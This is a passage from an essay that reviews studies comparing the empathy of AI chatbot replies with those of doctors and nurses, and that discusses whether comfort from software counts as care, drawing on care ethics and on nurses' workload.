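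In all 15 studies, raters judged empathy from written text. The raters were clinicians, students, members of the public and patients standing in for other patients. None had asked the question or received the answer as part of their own care.

The results differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one setting. Professionals replied to their own patients with the records to hand in only two of the studies. One of these, on messages to an American internal medicine service, found a fairly modest advantage for GPT-4 (0.48). In the other, dermatologists beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation. Two studies can't establish much, but these results are what one would expect if knowing the patient helps. Length also matters. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of the surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies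 did not differ significantly from theirs.

Weak competition only partly explains these results. The largest gap in the review (2.08) was between GPT-4 and patient relations officers, whose job includes answering complaints. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people read accounts of emotional experiences and compared AI replies with human ones. They found the AI replies more compassionate even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

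*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, reports a test much like that of Ayers and colleagues, but with newer models. Raters judged replies to Reddit health questions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and doctors. In more than 90 per cent of ratings, they agreed that Gemini's replies were empathetic. GPT-5 fell short of that level and did significantly worse than Gemini, but doctors did worse than both. GPT-5 is much more recent than GPT-4, so a newer model does not necessarily sound kinder.

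Machines have done less well against humans in more serious settings. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, from August 2026, concerns written explanations of end-of-life treatment in intensive care. Thirty health professionals rated AI and doctors almost equally for empathy, with about 42 per cent of the AI's scores and 43 per cent of the doctors' at 4 or above. The figure was 85 per cent for AI drafts that a doctor had revised. It looks as if the software supplies considerate phrasing and the doctor knows what a family needs to hear, though a second round of editing might improve any text.

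### Nurses, voices and real patients

Most of these experiments tested doctors. Two studies in the 2025 review included nurses, and only one reported on them separately. That study, a randomised trial at a Chinese outpatient reception desk where nurses answer patients' questions, compared nurses working alone with a GPT-3.5 system supervised by humans. Software transcribed the patients' speech, and the system's answers were played as audio. Raters scored the system's answers higher for empathy than the nurses' (a difference of 0.79), but they were reading transcripts, so a nurse's warm voice or her help getting somebody into a chair could not affect her score. People at a reception desk also mostly want to know where to go, so the trial provides little evidence about comforting patients on a ward.

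The other study used patients' messages to the American internal medicine service. Reviewers said whether they would use a reply and, if so, whether empathy was one of the reasons. That may be a fair test of a draft for the patient portal, but the study grouped nurses with doctors and other frontline staff, so it can't show how GPT-4 compares with nurses in particular.

No study in the review had listeners compare a voice system with clinicians. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (2026) examines Dora, a voice agent that telephones patients after cataract surgery. It has no human comparison, but it analyses how patients respond instead of using rating scales, much as conversation analysts did with nurses. In earlier calls, patients answered Dora's questions about their wellbeing after a delay and flatly, as if it were only collecting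 information. In later calls, they more often thanked it, answered with a rising tone, and sometimes asked how it was in return. Asking this suggests that they had begun to treat the call as a conversation, although some may have asked out of habitual politeness.

Patients' judgements are more mixed than clinicians'. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, found that people with cancer thought chatbots' answers to questions about cancer were more empathetic than doctors'. The clearest such result in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, is from a 2024 study in which 64 patients, who didn't know which answers were which, gave GPT-4's an average of 4.18 out of 5 and doctors' 2.70.

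However, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* reports that a patient panel gave the chatbot and the doctors the same median empathy score, 4, for replies meant to educate, with the doctors' scores spread slightly higher. Patients can evidently find a reply kind without being willing to rely on it. When the message involved a medical decision, about 49 per cent of the panel's ratings called the chatbot's reply untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with 7 per cent for the doctors'.

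Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to ordinary care in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*. They asked patients in emergency eye care to compare a clinician's routine discharge text with one that GPT-5 had written from the same clinical facts, without telling them which was which. As the title indicates, patients did not always prefer the same author for empathy and for wording.

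### The same words from a different author

Patients on a ward would normally know they were talking to software, and Howcroft and colleagues note that real services have to disclose it. Researchers have tested the effect of that knowledge by changing only who people think wrote a reply.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. Each participant described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by a language model. Participants who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who knew it came from an AI. The effect held for long and short replies, for quick and delayed ones, and for different models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring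 about them, rather than understanding them. Even people who thought the author was human gave lower ratings if they suspected that an AI had helped.

Believing that a human rather than an AI wrote a reply seems to have a fairly small effect on how empathetic people find it. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student's plan to repeat one of the nine studies, quotes a difference of 0.34 standard deviations in ratings of general empathy. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person who thought a human wrote the reply rated it higher than about 63 per cent of those who thought an AI did.

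Ruben and colleagues varied both the real author and the stated one, using the Reddit replies. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, and rated it as if they had asked the question. Their average scores for empathy, out of 5, were:

| Who wrote the reply | Readers told it was a chatbot | Readers told it was a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| A doctor | 2.33 | 2.58 |

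Replies scored about a quarter to a third of a point lower when readers believed a chatbot had written them, and about one point lower when a doctor had actually written them. When both kinds of reply were labelled correctly, which is the comparison closest to a hospital's real choice, ChatGPT's still scored higher than the doctors', by 3.30 to 2.58. They also scored higher on trust, by 3.58 to 3.12, although the label affected trust more than any other rating.

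Ruben and colleagues kept only participants who remembered who had supposedly written the reply. Twice as many of them had been told it was a doctor as had been told it was a chatbot. If the groups started out equal in size, the chatbot group lost more people who didn't believe or didn't notice the label. The two groups might then differ in more than the label, though this is unlikely to explain a full-point gap that depends on who actually wrote the replies.

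Other researchers have found less evidence that the label matters. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In the first of two experiments, 641 people rated texts by humans and by GPT-4. The researchers had chosen the texts that earlier readers thought sounded most human. Participants rated GPT-4's advice as better overall (by 0.41 standard deviations) and better at recognising the friend's emotional state (by 0.50), regardless of the label. No effect of the label met the researchers' threshold for significance, but average scores for both human and GPT-4 texts were 0.04 to 0.22 points lower under the AI label than under the human label on all four measures.

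The results could be compatible if labelling a reply as human or AI matters more to someone who is asking for comfort. Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own troubles, while Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice meant for somebody else. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also used bystanders in their compassion experiments, and these participants preferred the AI's replies even when they knew who had written them. A frightened patient needs comfort herself, so experiments with bystanders may underestimate how much she would mind getting it from an AI.

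Ratings also don't predict whom people will turn to. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign people to a source of empathy, when in life they can usually choose one. Given the choice, its participants tended to choose a human, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. Rubin and colleagues similarly found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over an AI. A person may like one letter better than another and still prefer to hear from a friend, so a higher rating for the AI's wording is no reason to expect people to choose the AI. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, nevertheless treats the difference between ratings and choices as a paradox.

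### What the scales measure

Elisabeth Assing Hvidt and two colleagues made the fullest criticism of this research in a 2026 paper on what they call "empty empathy talk". As Kimani summarises it, they object that the studies apply unvalidated, single-question scales to text taken out of context, and they conclude that automated empathy is a hollow shell because the system has no body and no feelings. Kimani accepts the criticism of the methods but thinks the conclusion cuts the discussion short, since patients' comfort is real to them.

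The complaint about scales is accurate, since 14 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed measured empathy with an unvalidated method, most often a single question with five possible answers. The exception used the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which has ten questions, and found the smallest advantage for a chatbot in the review. GPT-3.5 beat neurologists by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, or 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the advantage might therefore disappear with a better scale. But the study used only four patient emails, and the CARE measure was meant for consultations, so it may not suit emails.

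A crude scale is also a poor explanation for a large difference, because one vague question produces noisy answers, and noise usually makes a real difference harder to detect. A false difference would arise if raters rewarded something unrelated to empathy that chatbots do more than professionals, such as writing at length. The results for brief replies suggest that length accounts for part of the chatbots' advantage. Raters may also have known which replies came from a chatbot, despite the researchers' precautions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of questions about medicines, three evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers between 98.6 and 100 per cent of the time. If anything, recognising them would probably have lowered ChatGPT's marks for empathy.

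Adding questions would not necessarily help. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a Swedish-language study, licensed clinicians rated psychological advice on three kinds of empathy, and the three ratings were highly consistent with one another. But they could be consistent because they all measure how considerate the text sounds. Festor and colleagues asked readers whether the author seemed to have been through similar emotions or situations. Readers who had been told that an AI wrote the advice still gave GPT-4's texts an average of 3.23 out of 5. They can hardly have believed that the software had been through anything similar, so they were presumably rating how the text sounded.

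The objection about context is stronger. In *Digital health communication beyond computations*, Simonsen and Assing Hvidt (2026) argue that people bring a great deal to a text that isn't in it. They draw on fieldwork in Denmark, including observation of a nursing home nurse reading a GP's message. A professional's memory of a patient's earlier symptoms, for example, affects what a message means. Experiments with strangers' messages deprive the human participants of this advantage, and the two studies in which professionals knew their patients hint that such knowledge matters.

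The nurse on the surgical ward would do badly in most of these experiments. In the plain transcript he speaks fourteen words. He doesn't call the woman's worry understandable or praise her for asking, and "Did he?" contains no reassurance. A coder looking for empathetic phrases would find almost none, although the nurse had given her room to talk about her husband. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for further information because those implied that the conversation had continued. That was sensible for an experiment about single replies, but it removed the kind of reply that makes up most of listening.

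No rating could confirm or refute the charge that machine empathy is hollow. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) observe in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* that researchers on "empathic AI" often don't make clear what they mean by the term. In medicine, empathy has mostly meant understanding a patient's situation and knowing how to respond, and Simonsen and Assing Hvidt think this definition made machine empathy seem possible. If empathy requires feeling, a chatbot has none, but neither does the unfeeling nurse who comforted the woman just as well. Critics who apply this standard to software must also apply it to nurses, or explain what else the nurse had. One possible answer is responsibility for the patient, which bears on whether comfort from a machine counts as care.

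### What the experiments do to the capability argument

The experiments are good evidence against the capability argument as it applies to one part of nurses' emotional work, answering a worried person in writing. Readers often found the replies of now-obsolete models more empathetic than those of working professionals, even though nobody had taught GPT-3.5 the theory of consolation. In the study that used Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, clinicians used more empathetic language overall than the model did, but its developers had not instructed it to use any.

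A nurse's emotional work was never mainly about composing messages, as defenders of the argument can point out. But nurses do answer portal messages, so defenders who make this reply give up the argument for that part of the work.

The labelling experiments show that readers' beliefs about who wrote a reply affect how comforting they find it, even when the words are the same. This doesn't support the capability argument. The replies attributed to the human and the machine were identical, so the difference in comfort can't come from a skill the machine failed to learn. The belief that a person wrote something is also easy to put into words.

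*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that genuine empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment from the person who offers it, and that they value it less when it takes little effort or is automated. On this view, the nurse's remark that he will be on the ward when the woman comes back comforts her partly because it is a prediction about him. The same sentence would be false from a chatbot. The chatbot could truthfully tell her that a particular nurse will be there, if the hospital had arranged it, but her comfort would then come from the nurse.

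### What a single reply leaves untested

In nearly all of these experiments, the patient has already done the hardest part by putting their distress into words. The questions in the study by Ayers and colleagues averaged 180 words, and the 28-year-old mentioned freaking out three times, whereas the woman on the surgical ward only asked the same question twice. Researchers could give a system only those two questions and see whether it responds to the fear behind the second. Current models might well do so. But a high score for replying kindly to someone who says they are terrified is not evidence that a system can respond to unstated fear, and psychiatric nurses on the telephone sometimes worry most about the patients who sound calm.

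Trust is also hard to judge from one exchange. A reader who rates a reply for trustworthiness is reporting a first impression, whereas a patient on a ward learns whether the nurse came back at ten as promised. Quartz (2026) makes a similar criticism of the Reddit comparison, in which the chatbot never had to follow up or tell a patient something unwelcome. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) examined health conversations over several turns and found that the model's weaknesses in sensitivity became clearer as the conversations went on, because it had to plan ahead and react. The participants were acting out scenarios online, so they had less at stake than patients, and no doctors did the same task for comparison.

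*AI is beating doctors at empathy*, a University of Leicester commentary on this research, lists sitting in silence with a dying patient and sharing a moment of dark humour among the things AI cannot do. A text chatbot plainly cannot do the first. An experiment could test whether a voice agent can do the second, but studies of written replies to strangers cannot.

The experiments also end before anyone has to act. After talking to the woman, the nurse phoned the operating theatre about the delay, and he could have asked a colleague to check on her that evening. A written reply can recommend seeing a doctor, as ChatGPT's often did, but its score doesn't depend on whether the patient goes.

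A better test would randomly assign patients waiting for surgery to talk to a nurse or a voice agent, and tell them truthfully which it is. Researchers could then ask patients how frightened they were just before the operation, compare what the nurse and the agent had found out, and check whether that information, such as a detail about a patient's husband, had reached the evening shift.

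## Whether comfort from a machine counts as care

One trial came fairly close to this test. Kimani describes how Yahagi and colleagues randomly assigned 100 surgical patients to a preoperative consultation led by a nurse or one that used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group reported less anxiety, clearer information and more confidence in their decisions. Together with the empathy ratings, these results make it hard to deny that software can comfort frightened people.

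Kimani doesn't deny that the comfort is real, but she argues that it doesn't show anyone has cared for the patient. She calls the feeling "engineered comfort" and the practice of designing systems to produce it "engineered care."

### Tronto's four phases

Kimani takes her standard from the American political scientist Joan Tronto. *When do health and social care practitioners consider digital healthcare* explains that Tronto and Berenice Fisher divided caring into four phases, and that Tronto later matched each phase with a moral quality. First, somebody notices a need, which takes attentiveness. Then somebody takes responsibility for meeting it. Doing the work takes competence. Finally, the person receiving the care responds to it, and the carer needs responsiveness to find out whether it helped.

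The nurse on the surgical ward went through all four phases in a few minutes. He heard fear in the repeated question, treated it as his problem even though he was late, sat down and told the woman something useful, and stayed quiet long enough to learn how she took it. If he had noticed the fear and gone straight to the telephone, he would have been attentive without taking responsibility. Tronto (1993) makes a similar point about people who say they care about world hunger but do nothing about it. Listeners will doubt that such people know what they are talking about.

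Accepting responsibility isn't enough either. *Gerontechnologies, ethics, and care phases* recounts Tronto's example of officials who set out to improve maths teaching but appoint teachers who can't teach it. The study's own example is an older person at risk of falling who receives an alarm bracelet but can't remember how to use it, while the carers may believe they have dealt with the risk.

### Kimani's argument

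Kimani's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Software can give people real comfort.
2. Care also requires someone to take responsibility for the need behind the distress.
3. Software can't take that responsibility, and it can comfort people when nobody else has taken it.
4. Therefore the fact that someone feels comforted doesn't prove that anyone has cared for them.

The first premise is well supported over short periods, though Kimani notes that there is little evidence of lasting benefit. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Kimani defends it with Alan Cribb and Vikki Entwistle's argument that some goods, such as trust and being cared for, exist only within a relationship and amount to more than the feelings it produces. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the feelings are what matter.

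A more practical defence starts from cases where comfort is the wrong response. Suppose the woman goes home after her hip operation and tells a telephone agent that she is worried about her sore calf. The agent reassures her kindly and she stops worrying, but a sore calf after such surgery can mean a blood clot, and she needed someone to examine her leg. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *From Regulation to Support*, reviewed 53 studies of technology that intervenes in people's emotions and point out that unpleasant feelings can be useful. Frustration, for example, may lead patients to press for what they need. Comfort can therefore remove a patient's reason for asking for help.

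A well-designed agent would recognise the danger and alert a nurse. This doesn't refute the third premise, because an alert helps only if somebody has committed to answering it. Kimani accepts that software has agency in the limited sense that it affects what happens. She uses "responsibility" to mean an obligation to make sure the need is met.

Kimani accepts that comfort is valuable and that care may also have taken place. She worries more about what hospitals measure. According to the records argument, comforting disappears because nobody counts it. Kimani describes almost the opposite danger, in which a hospital counts comfort through satisfaction surveys and finds that software scores well, though the surveys don't show who would have acted if the patient had needed more than comfort.

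### The student at midnight

Kimani's main example is an anxious student who feels overwhelmed at midnight and turns to their university's mental health chatbot, which may feel easier than approaching a person. The chatbot replies with empathy, and the student feels heard and calms down enough to sleep. But nobody has judged how serious the distress is or whether it is getting worse.

Who should act next depends on what the student wrote. If it was about one bad night before an exam, probably nobody needs to act, just as a friend who listened at midnight would be unlikely to call a counsellor in the morning. If the student comes back night after night, a counsellor should offer to meet. If the messages suggest a risk of suicide, a clinician on duty should hear about it at once. The university has to arrange these responses before anyone uses the chatbot.

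The duty falls on the university because it offered the chatbot to students for this purpose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what people can reasonably expect of a chatbot depends on its role. A maths tutor that declines to discuss a user's loneliness may be behaving properly, but a mental health screening tool that did the same would seem faulty. They add that the company providing the chatbot is a third party to the relationship. If the student had confided in a general-purpose chatbot, the university would have had no part in the conversation. Some responsibility would presumably fall on the company, which is much less able to send someone to check on the student.

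Some students will stop confiding in the chatbot if counsellors read everything, but someone has to read some of the conversations to notice a student who is getting worse. A reasonable compromise is to follow up only with the student's consent, except in an emergency, and to explain this before the conversation starts.

### The objection from deception

An older objection is that machines comfort people by deceiving them. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, imagine a home for older people where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. The residents never need to talk to anyone except each other, family and community workers. They may be quite happy, but their happiness comes from the mistaken belief that the robots care about them and are pleased to see them.

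The objection is strongest as a claim about what makes a life go well. Someone whose friends secretly despise him is badly off even if he never finds out. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) likewise judges robot care by the objective elements of people's welfare rather than by their happiness. On this view, a survey showing that residents were content would not settle whether they were well cared for.

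Many people who confide in chatbots know they are talking to a machine, and it comforts them anyway. The objection about deception applies better to people with dementia, who may not be able to keep the difference between a machine and a person in mind. But Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that human carers often need to use white lies and misdirection with these patients too, so lying can't be what separates a robot from a good carer. However, a nurse who tells a white lie can be asked to justify it, and she can stop if it upsets the patient.

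American state laws address both deception and responsibility. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, reports that California forbids AI systems from implying a connection with licensed health professionals when no such professional oversees them. Illinois prohibits AI from delivering psychotherapy unless a licensed professional is in charge. The Illinois rule is closer to Kimani's concern because it would apply even to a chatbot clearly identified as one.

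### The tired nurse

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks care can develop within relationships that involve technology. He argues that people can't inspect one another's inner states, so their moral lives already depend on how others appear to feel. A patient judges a nurse by her face, voice and actions. If a machine gives the same appearance, it seems arbitrary to demand proof that it has feelings when nobody demands such proof from the nurse.

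Suppose a nurse at the end of a night shift is only surface acting. A man asks for the third time whether his daughter has phoned, and she answers warmly while wanting only to sit down. She passes Kimani's test for care, though she would fail one that required sincere feeling, because the man is her patient until the shift ends. If he becomes breathless, she has to respond, and she has to tell the day staff about his daughter. A nurse who felt deep sympathy for him but forgot the handover would do worse on Kimani's test.

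This is the best feature of Kimani's account. It doesn't depend on feelings that nobody can observe, and human carers can fail the test too. But she applies it inconsistently. She also objects that the student's chatbot has no moral interest in the student's welfare, and in her earlier paper she holds that real responsiveness requires a carer who can be affected by the patient. By that stricter standard, the tired nurse would not be caring for the man, however reliable she was. The argument from responsibility is stronger without this requirement.

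In the Dutch hospital that van Erp and colleagues studied, patients rarely kept the same nurse for long, so their care depended on each nurse passing responsibility to the next. Hospitals therefore arrange much of what makes a nurse responsible, and they might be able to make similar arrangements around software.

### When nobody else is listening

In *I Really Feel Heard by AI*, the anthropologist Zhan (2026) starts by asking why anyone would rather confide in a machine, and tells the story of Lily, a friend of six years. Lily finished a master's degree in London in 2024, couldn't find work and went back to her parents in southern China, where her boyfriend left her. Her parents told her it was her own fault. She shared a bedroom with her younger sister, so she waited until her sister was asleep before typing to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. When she asked whether the breakup was her fault, the chatbot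 answered no. She described it as "a blanket woven from words", and said she knew perfectly well that it wasn't a person.

Zhan calls this a care-patch, a temporary repair where human listening is scarce, slow or burdensome. Her position is strong because she compares the chatbot with what Lily would otherwise have had. There were no therapists in her town, and those she found online charged more than she could afford. Back in London, she went to an emergency department with a panic attack and was discharged without follow-up. She then spent six months on a charity's waiting list for free therapy without getting a therapist. The people running these services had professional duties that a chatbot lacks, but Lily still had nobody looking after her.

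More therapists would not have solved the whole problem. When Zhan asked why Lily hadn't come to her, Lily answered that Zhan was always the one who looked after others: "I didn't want to be your burden." She could talk to a chatbot without guilt because it had no troubles of its own. In *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children*, a mother of an autistic child turned to a chatbot with feelings that weren't convenient to share with other people. Hospital patients may also hold back when a nurse is obviously busy.

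Zhan worries that people will come to treat the patch as care. After six months of waiting, Lily began to think that others needed a therapist more and that perhaps she didn't need one at all. The waiting list seems more to blame than the chatbot, but the chatbot may have made the wait easier to bear, which would make it easier for everyone else to ignore.

A patch can also come between users and people who would have listened to them. *Painful conversations* discusses a chatbot for people with opioid addiction. About 65 per cent of its first users were supporting someone else with an addiction, so the designers built a second version for them. The website then asked visitors which group they belonged to, and gave both groups a chatbot to talk to instead of each other. Lily, by contrast, kept looking for people to talk to. Neither case shows which outcome is more common.

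### Whether a hospital can take responsibility

The nursing theorist Rozzano Locsin regards the competent use of technology as a way of caring, because a nurse who uses it well comes to know the patient more fully. This view has merit, since nurses have always worked through instruments, and a nurse who reads a blood pressure chart carefully is paying attention to a person. On Locsin's view, a nurse could also care for a patient through a chatbot if she used it to find out what the patient needed. Kimani agrees, provided that the nurse stays involved.

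Hippocratic AI already sells something like this. Its agents telephone patients after they leave hospital, and a nurse chooses the patient, starts the call and reviews the result. In the company's words, "the AI is the tool; the nurse is the clinician". If the nurse reads about the sore calf that afternoon and gets the woman to a doctor, the nurse has taken responsibility. The agent's kindness is then part of the nurse's care, much as a well-written leaflet would be.

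The arrangement can also exist only on paper. A nurse with eighty calls to review before lunch is formally responsible for all of them but can do little about most. Kimani borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nearest a failed automated system absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. Designers, managers and the company share the rest of the responsibility so widely that no one in particular feels bound to look after the patient.

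A nurse who reviews calls also sees only what the system saved. Some agents keep only selected details from earlier conversations, so a worry the patient mentioned in March may be missing from the record in April, and the nurse won't know to ask about it. If the software flags only the dangers its designers thought of, the nurse may never look at the calls it doesn't flag.

Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, suggest that designers make responsibility traceable by stating who makes the decisions and providing a route for passing cases to a human. They base this partly on studies of people planning their future medical care, who worried less about the software's accuracy than about who would really be deciding. A hospital could go further and check whether its route works by counting how often a worrying call led a nurse to contact the patient, and how long that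 took. It could also find out whether nurses had the authority to stop or change the calls.

So a hospital can take responsibility for someone whom software has comforted. The second premise is compatible with giving software part of the work, but not with assuming that buying the software provides the care.

### Nurses' interest in being irreplaceable

Nurses stand to gain if people believe that only nurses can care. Kimani cites Giovanni Rubeis, who in 2021 criticised nursing's picture of itself as a "guardian of humanity". The picture is flattering, but it also leaves nurses to deal with the harm to people that technology causes and the health system ignores. In 2001 Alan Barnard and Margarete Sandelowski warned that treating technology as the opposite of humane care may serve nurses' professional identity more than their patients.

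Nursology's *Artificial Intelligence and the Art of Human Caring in Nursing* (2025) warns that the screen becomes a barrier and the algorithm "a substitute for presence". In *The application of artificial intelligence in the context of person-centred care* (2026), Schönfelder, Cleland and colleagues see a use for AI in nursing but think the two conflict most over recognising someone as a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing* (2021), Stokes, who directed the American Nurses Association's ethics centre, and Palmer propose reserving the tasks closest to caring for human nurses.

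Nurses have been less wary of machines that raised their standing. In *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing*, Dillard-Wright and Smith note that only doctors once used stethoscopes and that the law at times barred nurses from putting needles into veins. Adopting these tools gave nurses scientific credibility and more authority. Nurses might not call comforting irreplaceable if software could instead take over a less prestigious part of the job, such as charting, which many would gladly give up.

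The companies that sell comforting software have an interest in calling it care, and nurses may have an interest in denying that it is. An interest in a claim doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask people other than nurses. Sparrow and Sparrow proposed having older people deliberate about robots in aged care to test whether using them is ethical. One could also ask people who do similar work in a different occupation.

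### What chaplains found missing

For *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 university chaplains from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Chaplains talk with students about grief, loneliness and stress, whether or not the student is religious. In sessions of about an hour, each chaplain built and tried four chatbots with a tool that needs no programming. One was for students in general, and the other three were for invented students who were questioning their identity, grieving or looking for spiritual support.

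The researchers grouped the chaplains' reflections under four themes: listening, connecting, carrying and wanting. The chaplains said they often listen by staying silent, while the chatbots answered everything at once. The chaplains missed the facial expressions and the warmth of having another person in the room. The chatbots also seemed to want too much from the user, such as more information or another message. One chaplain noted that a student who writes "I recently lost my mother" gets 300 words back.

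Carrying is the theme closest to Kimani's argument. The chaplains described taking on part of a student's worry and staying with the student over time. One said that people often have the answer within themselves, but need "help to carry that". Another objected that a chatbot can give any kind of information without taking responsibility for it.

A designer could fix some of these faults quite easily. Shorter replies and longer pauses would help, and a voice agent could do more than the typed chatbots that the chaplains tried, each for only about five minutes. The complaint about carrying would remain even with better design, because it concerns who stays with the student afterwards, and a university could answer it only by making that somebody's job.

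The chaplains, who work outside nursing, reached much the same view as Kimani, but their own work is also at stake. The researchers didn't ask any students. One Norwegian chaplain said that some of the young people who came to her had already been talking to Snapchat's AI. It seemed to help them in a way, but they still wanted to see her. She couldn't know about any who felt better and never came.

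## What happens when software takes over part of the job

Students could still see the Norwegian chaplain because nobody had proposed replacing her with Snapchat's AI. Whether hospital patients keep the choice of talking to a person depends on what the hospital wants the software for. Some hospitals want it to do paperwork so that nurses have more time with patients. Others want it to take over some of the contact with patients, such as phoning them after they go home, but good results with paperwork are not evidence that software should make those calls.

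The two uses overlap in practice. Twenter (2026) reports in *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* that 32 per cent of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for teaching patients, communication and administration. A nurse who asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet has less to write, but also leaves a little of the explaining to the chatbot.

### Time saved on paperwork

Nurses spend about a quarter of their working time on electronic documentation, according to research cited in *Prioritizing nurse–patient relationships in the digital transformation of nursing* (Topaz and Lipschuetz, 2026), which also cites an estimate of up to 40 per cent. Studies report that AI tools cut charting time by about 20 to more than 50 per cent. In one trial, 40 nurses working with virtual patients saved about 40 per cent of their charting time. Virtual patients don't interrupt a nurse who is checking a draft, and Topaz and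 Lipschuetz acknowledge that nobody knows how well such savings last on real wards.

A large percentage reduction in time can also apply to a small task. According to the consultancy McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, the American hospital group Mercy Health cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83 per cent. A nurse who used to spend ten minutes on those notes would save about eight minutes.

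Nurses themselves report more modest time savings. In the *2026 State of Nursing Report* by Incredible Health, a company that recruits nurses, half of regular AI users said their last use had saved little or no time. Among users with training, 24 per cent saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16 per cent of those without. Training may explain the difference, but hospitals that train their staff may also buy better software.

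Topaz and Lipschuetz ask, "Who owns the time created by technology?" They fear that hospitals will use it to give each nurse more patients. In a hypothetical case, a nurse with five patients spends a quarter of a twelve-hour shift charting, and software halves that time. If each patient needs the same amount of care, one more patient would use up the hour and a half saved.

| | Time spent charting | Time left for each patient |
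|---|---|---|
| Five patients, no software | 3 h | 1 h 48 min |
| Five patients, charting halved | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 6 min |
| Six patients, charting halved | 1 h 48 min | 1 h 42 min |

If a nurse takes on a sixth patient, each patient gets slightly less of the nurse's time than before the hospital bought the software. Charting time would have to fall by two thirds for the other five to lose nothing. The sixth patient needs a nurse too, and a hospital that is short of staff may reasonably decide to use the saved time this way. But it can't also claim that the software has given nurses more time at the bedside.

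Topaz and Lipschuetz argue mainly from hospitals' financial incentives, rather than from studies that tracked where the saved minutes went. They propose caps on workload, minimum standards for time with patients, and audits to check that managers comply. They want these protections in union contracts where possible, so that administrators can't simply drop them. They admit that nobody knows how much time different patients need, so any minimum would be partly guesswork. Nurses would not spend all of the protected time on relational work, since the Dutch nurses in van Erp and colleagues' study sometimes withdrew from patients because continued contact was too demanding.

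### What nurses expect from the software

For *Navigating artificial intelligence in home healthcare*, Karnehed, Larsson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 Swedish nurses who treat slow-healing wounds in people's homes. The nurses described work that was relational, embodied and adaptive. A patient who keeps seeing the same nurse doesn't have to explain at every visit that she showers first, takes her painkiller and waits for the anaesthetic to work. One nurse said such things were important "even though they are not so visible".

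The embodied part includes pressing the skin beside a wound to feel whether it gives way underneath, and recognising an infection partly by its smell. The adaptive part may mean using a kitchen chair as an instrument table. The nurses explained all this quite clearly to an interviewer. Software that assesses wounds from photographs would be unable to feel or smell them, even with a better description of the work. This part of the case against automation therefore doesn't depend on the work being impossible to describe.

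The nurses hoped AI might help with documentation and with tracking how wounds heal, but their existing systems had added to their administrative work. One estimated that she and her colleagues spent between half and three quarters of their time on documentation and other work in these systems. This is only one nurse's impression, but even half would be twice the average that Topaz and Lipschuetz cite. The nurses had also seen automatic medicine dispensers work well for some patients, while others sent them back or, according to one nurse, threw them down the stairs.

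The critical care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* were more hopeful that the technology would free up time. The researchers held seven focus groups with 38 nurses in Istanbul in 2026 to discuss five invented situations, including one in which an AI system makes a persuasive but misleading recommendation. Many nurses wanted help with documentation, dose calculations and moving patients, and one expected this to allow more one-to-one care. They insisted on checking any recommendation at the bedside. One said "We cannot blame AI" if a patient came to harm because nurses had followed bad advice.

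About 92 per cent of the Istanbul nurses had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care. Most of the Swedish nurses also had little or no experience of AI, but they knew what earlier digital systems had done to their working day. This may be why they were less confident that AI would give them time back, although the two groups also differed in country and type of work.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what nurses do, what they value and how their current systems fail them, but weak evidence of what unfamiliar software can do. A nurse in Istanbul who says that robots will never show empathy as nurses do is making a prediction, and neither study asked patients. The randomised trial by Yahagi and colleagues is better evidence of whether software can calm someone before an operation than interviews with nurses are.

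### Agents that telephone patients

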